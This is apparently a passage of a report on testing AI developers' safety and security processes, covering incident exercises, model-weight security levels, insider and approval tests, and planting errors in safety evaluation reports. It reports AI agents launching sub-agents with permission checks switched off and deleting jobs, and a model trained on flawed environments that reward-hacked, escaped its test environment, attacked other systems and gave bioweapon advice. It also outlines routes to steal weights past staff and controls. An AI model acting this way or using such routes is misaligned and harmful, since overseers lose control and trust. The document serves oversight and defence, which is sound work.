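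In the manual's example of a good repair, several organizations in a city are confused about who does what after a chemical spill. The city will hold a seminar to clear up the confusion and finish planning it within 90 days. This repair is specific and has a deadline, but the city could hold the seminar on time and leave everyone as confused as before.

A better repair includes a test of whether it worked. At Dunmore, the head of infrastructure might have 14 days to stop the scheduling software from restarting paused runs. The controllers would then pause another decoy and check an hour later whether it was still stopped. To retest the engineers' confidence in their own authority, the controllers would need a new drill with different people on call and a different story, because everyone will recognize the old one. The controllers should keep the 30-minute limit and the definitions of the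 measures so that they can compare the results.

Grance and colleagues recommend holding exercises regularly and after organizational changes. AI developers reorganize often, so the deputy named in a six-month-old plan may now run a different team.

### CISA's exercises with AI companies

The best-known government exercises on AI incidents tested how organizations share information. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with dozens of AI experts. SC Magazine's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* describes it as the first tabletop exercise for AI. According to CISA, the players practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

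CISA later held a second exercise. Both exercises brought together companies, federal agencies and international participants to find out what an AI incident requires beyond the usual response to a cyberattack, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The law-firm blog Alston Privacy describes a scenario published by CISA that includes AI-assisted phishing and an employee tricked into downloading a malicious model into the company's systems.

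The lessons went into a playbook that CISA (2025) released that January. It describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA urged its partners to build the playbook into their own incident response and to send feedback.

These exercises were a sensible way to write a procedure, but they didn't test an existing one. They also dealt mainly with what happens once a company knows it has an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have had little use for a guide to sharing information with the government until it understood its own warnings.

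The scenario is also dated because it imagines human attackers using AI or tampering with it, which was natural in 2024. An updated version might begin with a company that finds an AI developer's address in its logs and doesn't know whom to call. The developer's players would start in another room, unaware of the incident, and the controllers would time how long the two groups took to make contact.

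### Do preparedness exercises work?

The evidence that exercises improve real emergency responses is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* selected 29 papers and found benefits and limitations for tabletops, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. It concludes that there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. But it also asks for more rigorous evaluation of them, which is a reason for some doubt about that conclusion.

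Part of the problem is what researchers measure. The studies that *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarizes report better teamwork, knowledge and self-confidence among health workers after exercises. One study tested participants' knowledge before and after training, observed their skills against a checklist during an exercise, and then interviewed them. These measures are reasonable, but self-confidence is a doubtful sign of readiness, as with Dunmore's players, who were confident that they could stop a run in 28 minutes.

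*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls exercises essential and reviews ways to improve them. The review is useful for designing an exercise, but it doesn't address whether to hold one.

Better evidence would be hard to get because major emergencies are rare and no city would agree to go ten years without exercises as a comparison. Organizations that exercise often also tend to have more money and more careful managers, so they would probably respond better even without the exercises.

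*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* distinguishes the benefit to individuals, who learn the plan by practising it, from the benefit to the organization, which discovers gaps in its planning, training and resources. The long-term evidence needed to show that individuals learn this way is missing. Establishing that exercises expose gaps takes much less evidence, because a single exercise can reveal that a page went to a silent phone. A developer can justify an exercise on that basis alone, provided it then fixes the gaps it finds.

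*Major challenges and barriers* lists unequal power and organizational hierarchy, both identified in earlier research, among the barriers to good exercises. If hierarchy makes it harder to hold a useful exercise in a hospital, it will probably do the same at an AI developer where the person who wants to launch a model also sets the budget.

### Finding a fault and leaving it

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. The exercise showed that many residents without cars would be unable to leave. FEMA postponed some follow-up work for lack of money, and the plans for moving those residents were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later. Some of the rescue and medical arrangements that responders used after Katrina came from the exercise, but a US House committee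 concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly applied its lessons.

Britain had a similar experience with Exercise Cygnus. Over three days in October 2016, more than 900 people took part in a simulated influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's preparations could not cope with a severe pandemic, and set out 22 lessons. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, officials had completed work on only eight. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, so for four years hardly anyone outside government could ask about progress on the lessons.

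The repairs would not necessarily have prevented either disaster. Katrina overwhelmed defences that no evacuation plan could have strengthened. Players in Cygnus dealt mostly with an influenza outbreak that had already spread widely, so they could learn little about containing a new coronavirus early. Still, both exercises found serious faults in time to fix them, but other work took priority. An AI developer is at least as likely to put off repairs, because it always has another model to release.

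### Are tabletops theatre?

A sceptic could take all this as proof that tabletop exercises are only for show. Executives spend two hours agreeing that communication is important, and the company can then tell a regulator that it exercises its plans. The company also chooses the scenario and the facilitator and writes the report. The purposes HSEEP lists for a tabletop include greater "general awareness" and changed "perceptions", which almost any meeting could achieve.

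A tabletop exercise is good at showing what people don't know, though the sceptic is right that it can't show what they will do under pressure. If nine people give five different answers about who can stop a run, they can't hide the confusion by acting. The players in the Pam and Cygnus exercises also found real problems, and the failure came in the months afterwards.

An outsider can judge an exercise fairly well by its paperwork. The designers should have written down what would count as failure before the exercise began, and at least one thing should have failed. Each repair should have an owner, a deadline and a retest date, and the board should receive a list of overdue repairs. British ministers in 2019 would have found such a list more useful than another exercise.

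## How can access to model weights be tested?

Someone has to take model weights deliberately, whereas a warning can get lost by accident. Tests of access therefore need people to play the attacker and try to get past the developer's staff as well as its software.

Stolen weights are unusually easy to use. Google DeepMind (2025) points out that whoever has them can remove most of the model's safeguards. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief needs little beyond the computing power to run the model, and avoids the enormous cost of training one. The developer also can't recall the stolen copy.

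Those who might steal model weights include criminal gangs, foreign intelligence services, and employees acting for money or out of anger. Honest employees are a risk too, because thieves can trick or blackmail them. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Most are technical, but one category is about recruiting people, through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Experts disagreed about many of the methods, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

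### RAND's five security levels

The same RAND report introduced the scale that most people in the field now use. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None: red teaming starts at SL2 |
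| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Outside reviews, and drills to find and educate staff who break the rules |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings, and a well-funded outside red team that also tests for insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, and attempts to extract the weights |
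| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet found |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that stops at SL2 could have strong passwords without knowing whether a resentful engineer could steal the weights.

The levels are informed judgements based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, not a record of which defences have worked. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. A developer could implement every measure on the SL3 list and still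 have its weights stolen by a criminal gang, and the tests in the right-hand column are the best way to find out in advance whether that could happen.

RAND judged in a 2024 report that Security Level 5 (SL5) was impossible to achieve. Most of the work since then has aimed to make it achievable. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, proposed a national effort to do so in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, who are working on a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

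RAND has also extended the scale to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to attack the techniques and know-how that make models better. An employee can give away some of these secrets in a short conversation, which limits on outbound data can't prevent. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, where each person knows only what their work requires. A red team could test this by having an employee spend a week asking colleagues about a project the employee isn't part of, and counting how many answer.

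### Where developers place themselves

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale directly. Version 3.1 of its safety framework, published in April 2026, raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That means RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Setting this standard doesn't show that the company has met it.

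Anthropic gives its more capable models "ASL-3" protection, a level on its own scale. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) says this should protect the weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. This claim excludes state attackers with new methods and "sophisticated insiders".

The second exclusion, sophisticated insiders, covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. Even an ordinary engineer who could ask for an afternoon's access qualifies. A test of access should examine these people most closely. Anthropic has controls that make theft harder for them, but it doesn't claim that those controls would be enough.

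Anthropic kept the same scope in its August report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet defend against the excluded attackers.

OpenAI lists its protections in its governance framework without placing itself on RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another commentary, estimates that frontier developers are broadly at SL3. That seems generous, at least for Anthropic, since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. But outsiders can only compare lists of controls, which don't show how well the controls perform.

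### What to ask about each control

When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it described limits on outbound data and two-person approval. OpenAI has similar controls and blocks most outbound connections from the environments where its models run. Each of these controls depends on people, so a red team can test it.

| Control | Question for the test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who has access | Does access end when someone changes job? | People who moved or left last quarter and can still get in |
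| Approval by a second person | Does the second person ever refuse? | Planted improper requests that the approver refuses, and those the approver reports |
| Logging | Does anyone read the logs? | Planted suspicious entries that a reviewer asks about |
| Limits on outbound data | Does anyone act on the alarm? | Minutes until somebody blocks the transfer |
| Hardware keys and approved devices | Will the help desk find a way round them? | Calls that end with a new login |
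| Staff screening | Do outside suppliers screen as carefully? | Supplier staff with no completed check |

The first of these takes little skill to test. The red team can start by comparing recent job changes with the list of active accounts, as an auditor would. It can then ask a volunteer who has changed jobs to try their old access, because an account that looks closed in one system may still work in another.

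Approval by a second person is the control most likely to weaken over time, because the approver is usually a busy colleague who wants to help. The red team should begin with the approval records. If they show 4,000 approvals last year and no refusals, approvers are probably not checking requests carefully, and a test would add little. Otherwise, a few engineers who know about the test could submit 20 improper requests among their ordinary ones, such as one that cites a project that has ended or one that asks for far more access than the task needs.

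If the approvers grant all 20 test requests, the company can be about 95% confident that they refuse fewer than 14% of such requests. If they refuse all 20, they might still grant up to 14%, and at that rate someone who could make ten attempts would have a 78% chance of success. The approvers therefore need to report strange requests as well as refuse them, so that the company can stop someone before they make ten attempts.

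Limits on outbound data depend on staff responding to alarms in time. Anthropic says that capping the transfer rate makes stealing model weights slower and easier to detect, because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is 100 megabits a second. Copying them would take about 44 hours. If an alarm goes off when the copying starts and someone stops it within an hour, the thief gets about 2% of the file. If the alarm goes off at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, the thief will have had the whole file for about 19 hours. A test of the cap should therefore measure how quickly staff respond to the alarm and what they do about it.

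Logs have a similar weakness, and AI agents make it worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made an innocent mistake, but has no record to confirm this. A red team should find out which people and agents the logs leave out before it tests whether anyone reads the logs.

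### Testing for insiders

To test defenses against malicious insiders, the exercise controllers can recruit a trusted employee to play one. The employee keeps their normal access and tries to copy a decoy file that is the same size as the model weights but filled with random numbers, so no real weights leak if the attempt succeeds. The controllers record how far the employee got, what raised the first alarm, and how long it took for someone to question the employee. The employee should carry a signed letter explaining the exercise, in case a guard or a lawyer gets involved.

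RAND's integrity tests are harder to run well. A company could send some of its staff a fake offer of well-paid consulting work, like the offers spies use. It is better to count who reports the offer than who accepts it, because counting acceptances would amount to baiting employees, and some would reply out of curiosity. A real intelligence service might approach fifty people and need only one to agree, so one early report could protect the others.

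No company should simulate blackmail, but it can hold a tabletop exercise in which the head of security and the head of personnel talk through what would happen to an engineer who reported being blackmailed over gambling debts. If in practice the engineer would lose access to the weights and any chance of promotion, engineers in that position will keep quiet, and the company should change how it treats those who report.

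### How banks test themselves

Developers wouldn't have to invent a way of combining these tests, because banks already have one. The Bank of England launched CBEST, its scheme of threat-led penetration tests, in 2014. The ECB followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by the authorities to run such a test at least every three years. The schemes differ in detail but follow much the same steps:

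1. The firm appoints a control group to act as its exercise controllers and keep the test secret from everyone else.
2. The control group chooses what to test, starting from services whose failure would do serious damage, such as payments. The regulator has to accept the scope, which makes it harder for the firm to leave out the part it is worried about.
3. Specialists in threat intelligence work out who would attack this particular firm and how. They look for whatever a real attacker could find, such as leaked passwords or staff who describe their jobs too fully online. The testers turn this into scenarios.
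4. The testers attack the live systems. They try to reach agreed targets and prove that they got there without doing harm.
5. The testers and defenders meet and replay the attack together. DORA's rules allow ten weeks for this after the attack ends.
6. The firm writes a repair plan, which goes to the regulator. Supervisors can then ask about the repairs for as long as they remain unfinished.

The replay is probably the most useful step for testing an organization. In the replay, the testers can point out that they set off an alarm at 14:05, and the analyst who closed it can explain why they did. Perhaps the backup system sets off the same alarm every day. Without the replay, the report would record only that the defenders missed the attack.

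The regulator follows the test as it happens, and under DORA it confirms afterwards that the firm ran the test properly. DORA lets some firms use their own testers, but they must hire outside testers for every third test and get threat intelligence from an outside provider every time. The largest banks must always hire outside testers.

The Bank of England publishes reviews of what CBEST tests have found, without naming firms, and the same basic weaknesses keep recurring. Testers find weak passwords, login details stored where an intruder can read them, staff with more access than they need, and badly configured systems. They also find employees they can trick and security teams that don't notice the intrusion. These firms have some of the best-funded security departments in the world and know that they will be tested eventually, so AI developers, most of which have grown much faster, are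 unlikely to do better.

The reviews mostly describe weaknesses instead of counting them, so they don't show whether banks are improving. They are better evidence that this kind of test finds faults than that it makes banks safer.

An AI developer could copy most of this. The service to protect would be the storage and use of the weights, including the parts that cloud companies handle, and the target would be a decoy file. But three years is a long time between tests for a company that rebuilds its computing clusters every few months, so a smaller yearly test would suit it better. The developer would also need a substitute for the regulator. The EU's code for AI companies includes security red teaming, but no AI regulator yet agrees on the scope of a test and monitors the attack as the Bank of England does.

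### Tests of guards, screeners and staff

Other fields have tested people for decades and have published some of the scores.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack at each American nuclear power plant at least once every three years to test its guards. The attackers carry weapons fitted with lasers and win if they reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core. By the late 1990s, an earlier version of the programme had found significant weaknesses at 27 of the 57 plants tested, although the plants knew months ahead when the attackers were coming. Failures have since become much rarer, with at most a handful a year among roughly twenty plants tested. Much of this improvement is probably real, because the plants spent heavily on guards and barriers after the attacks of September 2001, but some of it may reflect the guards' practice at this particular test.

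The commission scores exercises by whether the attackers could have caused the disaster that the guards are there to prevent. This method is worth borrowing for developers, who can score a test by whether the red team stole the decoy weights. A test in which the red team finds thirty minor faults but never gets near the weights is mostly good news, unlike one in which it steals them through a single fault.

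The worst published result comes from airports. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. ABC News reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96%. One investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. As with OpenAI's monitoring in June 2026, the equipment worked and the failure came at the next step.

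The government reassigned the agency's acting head and retrained its screeners. Peter Neffenger, who took over the agency that summer, told Congress that it had focused too much on keeping the queues moving. A developer's approvers and help desk face similar pressure, because their colleagues notice delays every day but may never notice a theft. In 2017 ABC News reported that investigators were still getting through about 80% of the time. Seventy attempts is a small sample, and the full results are secret, but the results would still be poor after correcting for any plausible error.

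Phishing tests are the cheapest to repeat. An employer sends its staff fake versions of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords, and trains anyone who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) is the best study of whether this training helps. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and colleagues sent ten fake emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system, whom they randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none.

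Trained employees fell for the phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. People who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people who reached the training page left within a minute. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a training exercise are probably more careful to begin with.

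The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A company can therefore get a good score by choosing an email that few employees are likely to click on. More than half of the employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

RAND's drills to "identify and educate" careless staff look rather weak in this light, at least the educating part. A developer with several thousand employees should assume that somebody will click on a phishing email. A more useful test starts with one employee's stolen password and measures how close the testers can get to the weights and how soon a colleague reports the email.

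### What developers disclose

None of the large developers seems to publish results like these about itself. OpenAI has promised red teaming and penetration tests but doesn't say what they have found.

Anthropic has published the most on this subject. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers moved to security and safeguards. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Each team had to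 meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

This was a serious and expensive effort, and it addressed the right controls. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had access before or afterwards, so its description would fit a cut in standing access from 500 people to 400 as well as a cut to 30. It also doesn't say what the exit criteria were, or whether anyone tried to trick the staff once the work was done.

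The company's later plans leave the same gap. In its public roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of bad behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" was about getting past the filters that stop people using models to make biological weapons. Anthropic completed it in October with an automated system that matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. That is a good result for model red teaming, but it doesn't test whether a second approver ever refuses.

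Anthropic has also built a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. The company spent most of the effort measuring how much this would slow its staff down, and says it did not focus on matching physical security. Measuring the slowdown is sensible because employees find ways around controls that stop them working. A red team could use the same prototype to see which controls people evade first.

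The most informative disclosures describe things that went wrong. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but never reached the weights. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but if they had been copying something, that fast response would not have made up for the slow detection.

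Screening was a larger problem at the same kind of supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where the filters against biological weapons weren't running for eleven months. The suppliers had vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many suppliers' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. Using a model is very different from holding its weights, but Anthropic had relied on other companies' screening, which a red team could have tested by applying for a job at one of them.

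### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. A report that the help desk gave out a login on four calls out of ten would encourage attackers to try the same thing. Even a vague hint can help an attacker. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights and has withheld caveats about six of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that it doesn't reveal which six, which is reasonable because an attacker who knew which four had no caveats could focus on the others. Publishing results could also make the tests worse by leading security chiefs to ask for easier ones.

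A company can show its test results to a regulator without publishing them. Banks do this under CBEST, and the Bank of England then publishes the common weaknesses without naming the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports to Congress on how many mock attacks succeeded but withholds the details of how they succeeded.

Anthropic already lets some outsiders read text it withholds from its public reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February risk report with five passages missing from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic says it will ask reviewers who see the withheld text whether it was right to withhold it. These reviews covered what the models might do rather than whether staff can protect the weights, but the same arrangement would work for both.

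Anthropic says it shares the full version of its security roadmap with every full-time employee, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Staff need to know what they are working towards, but this means any spy among them can read the roadmap too. That makes it hard to argue that letting a few cleared officials at a regulator read it would be an unacceptable risk.

Regulators sometimes leak, and the airport results became public because somebody gave them to a journalist. To reduce that risk, officials could read the most sensitive findings at the developer's offices and take no copies. It is harder to protect a company's identity in an anonymous summary, because a reader who knows that one of five AI companies failed a test can make a decent guess at which. It would be safer to name the company and publish only the date of its last test, who ran it, and how many repairs are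 overdue.

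## How can the sign-off on safety evaluations be tested?

A developer can approve a dangerous model through honest mistakes. An engineer might test last week's version of the model or leave out a run that crashed, and the reviewers who approve the release might read a tidy report and miss the error. To test the sign-off, the people running the exercise deliberately put mistakes like these into a report and count how many the reviewers find.

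The controllers first need to know who reads what, and where a wrong result could get through.

### OpenAI's sign-off, step by step

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests of a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have become dangerous. Staff send the scores, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

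The group decides whether the model has reached a High level of ability, meaning it could make existing dangers significantly worse, or a Critical level, meaning it could create new ones. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

For a model at the High level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose changes. The chief executive or an appointee decides, and can accept the remaining risk. The leadership may also decide without the advisory group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

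| Step | How a false or incomplete result could pass |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the process applies | Staff treat a new version as a minor update, so nobody runs the tests |
| Automated tests | Staff test the wrong version, or mistake the model's refusals for inability |
| Capabilities Report | The authors leave out a failed run because they don't think it matters |
| Advisory group's view of the model's abilities | The scores are too low, and the group accepts them without a deep dive |
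| Safeguards Report | The evidence comes from an earlier product that worked differently |
| Leadership's decision | Executives read the recommendation but not the doubts behind it |
| Board committee | Nobody on the committee asks for the underlying reports |

The process is much better at catching scores that are wrongly high than scores that are wrongly low. A high score will probably lead the group to order more work, and someone will find the mistake. After a low score, the group may conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. Controllers should therefore plant mostly errors that make a model look safer than it is.

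OpenAI's September guidelines add a dissenting report and vetoes, but they concern training runs. A release apparently still follows the older process.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's current policy depends less on fixed rules and more on a persuasive written argument. Every few months the company publishes a Risk Report covering several models, including some used only internally. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. In its section on models that might act against their developer's intentions, Anthropic bases its conclusion on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly, the ability to do something harmful without revealing it in their reasoning or actions.

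In an argument like this, one weak claim can matter more than all the others. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. A controller with time to plant only one error should put it in the evidence for the first claim.

Anthropic has several kinds of reviewer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and another by METR. The August report also includes a review by Claude. According to thezvi, Claude raised a reasonable concern about the tests of the models' behaviour, which is that a company that knows what it will measure may improve the measurement rather than the behaviour. Planted errors are especially suitable for testing an AI reviewer, because the controllers can test it hundreds of times and it can be run without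 any memory of the previous report.

After finding the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters on contractors' platforms, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The people who approved the original rating had apparently assumed that the filters were on, and they could have checked every step of the reasoning without finding the problem.

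### Planting errors in a report

Suppose Dunmore, the invented developer whose on-call staff were slow to pause a run, wants to test its safety reviewers. The controllers take the evaluation report for a model that Dunmore retired last year, so no real release depends on the result. They change the model's name and the dates, plant ten faults, and seal a dated list of the faults before the review begins.

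The controllers could instead plant the faults in a live report, which the reviewers would probably take more seriously. But the controllers would then have to reveal the faults before any recommendation reached the leadership, and give the reviewers time to assess the correct version. A mock report is a better place to start, because a planted figure that slipped into the real record would create the danger the test was meant to detect.

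Six of the ten faults might look like this:

| Planted fault | What the report shows | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model version | Scores from a version nine days older than the one Dunmore wants to release | Compare the version number in the test logs with the release candidate's |
| Missing result | Four hacking tests, although the plan listed five | Read the plan |
| Threshold moved afterwards | A score of 62% against a limit of 65%, although the plan set the limit at 60% | Check when the limit changed, and who changed it |
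| Refusals counted as failures | A low score in biology, because the model declined a third of the questions | Read a sample of the answers |
| Borrowed evidence | A monitor that catches 95% of misuse in a chatbot, cited for a model that will run programs on its own | Ask what the monitor was watching |
| Overstated conclusion | "No expert thought the model was dangerous", although one expert never replied | Count the replies |

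A reviewer can find only the last of these from the report alone. To find the others, Dunmore's reviewers would need the plan, the logs or the model's answers, and enough time to read them. If they miss the wrong version because they weren't allowed to see the logs, they need access to the logs rather than training in careful reading.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to move a threshold. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds in the August report. thezvi found the new wording on AI research acceptable but worried that the biological weapons threshold had become too narrow. thezvi also expects any leading developer to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Reviewers should at least ask whether the company already knew the model's score when it changed the threshold.

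The controllers should track each fault from the first reader to the person making the decision. Suppose Dunmore's reviewers find four of the ten faults. Three of those appear in the advisory group's recommendation, and one appears in the two-page summary that the chief executive reads. A score of four out of ten would overstate how well the sign-off worked, because the chief executive, who makes the decision, learned of only one fault.

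The reviewers should also receive some reports with no planted faults, so that nobody can get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software errors. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

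Suppose the reviewers find 4 of the 10 planted faults and 6 real ones that the controllers didn't know about. If they found the same share (40%) of the real faults, the report contained 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 real faults, and 9 remain undetected.

This assumes that planted and real faults are equally likely to be found, which often won't be true. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, such as a wrong number in a table, while a real fault may be a test that never measured the right thing. If real faults are half as likely to be found, the reviewers found only 20% of them, so there were 30 in total and 24 remain. Controllers can make the assumption more plausible by planting copies of faults from the company's past reports.

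Ten planted faults also give only a rough estimate. Finding four of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That uncertainty alone means the number of real faults could be anywhere from 8 to 49. Dunmore can't tell from one exercise whether its report is nearly clean, but it does know that whoever wrote the report missed six real faults. It can improve the estimate by repeating the exercise with different reports.

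Anthropic carried out something like this test by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of old transcripts that found all four of the break-ins the company already knew about. Those four worked like planted faults, and finding them all is encouraging. But a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like, so it may be better at finding them than unfamiliar incidents.

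### What happened when medical journals planted errors

Medical journals have run the best-known experiments on whether expert reviewers find planted errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found.

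Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each was due to receive three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, or about 29%. Some then attended a workshop or received a self-teaching package. Averages rose only to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third, and the researchers concluded that short training had only a slight effect.

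The reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting a paper found fewer errors than those who did, as expected, since finding errors is a reason to reject a paper. A reviewer's approval may therefore show only that the reviewer found few problems, even if there were many.

Safety reviewers may do better than this. They can demand the logs and question the authors, and several of them read the same report. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, work alone, and can't see the raw data. If each of five safety reviewers independently had a 29% chance of finding a given fault, at least one of them would find it 82% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because people tend to notice the same obvious problems. In all three papers, the error that most of Schroter's reviewers noticed was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

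Safety reviewers could also do worse because they work for the company that wants to release the model and may see very few serious faults in a year. People are bad at noticing rare things. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A mock report with ten faults will therefore probably make reviewers look more alert than they usually are.

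### The flaws that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

There is also evidence of weak review at Anthropic, which trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments. These are practice tasks with rules for rewarding success. If the rules are faulty, a model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may learn to cheat elsewhere.

To test the effect of faulty training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems, and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the simulations based on recent cybersecurity incidents. Approving a faulty environment is therefore a safety decision, even though it may look like routine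 quality control.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person decided whether each flag was right. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewards that models could get by cheating to tasks that didn't work. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review before models could train on it again.

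Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It doesn't say how often this happened. The figure of over 10% isn't the reviewers' error rate, because some of those environments may never have reached a reviewer and some had only minor faults. The figure does show that a lot of faulty material had got through.

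Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should help if the reviewers were applying a loose rule, but it may not if they had too many flags to review in the time available, because a stricter rule gives them more work. To test which explanation is right, the company could disguise the 80 environments it already knows are flawed and put a few back into the queue each week. If reviewers caught 60 of the 80, the company could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between about 65% and 84%. It could then check whether they missed more in busy weeks.

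### Replaying a past decision

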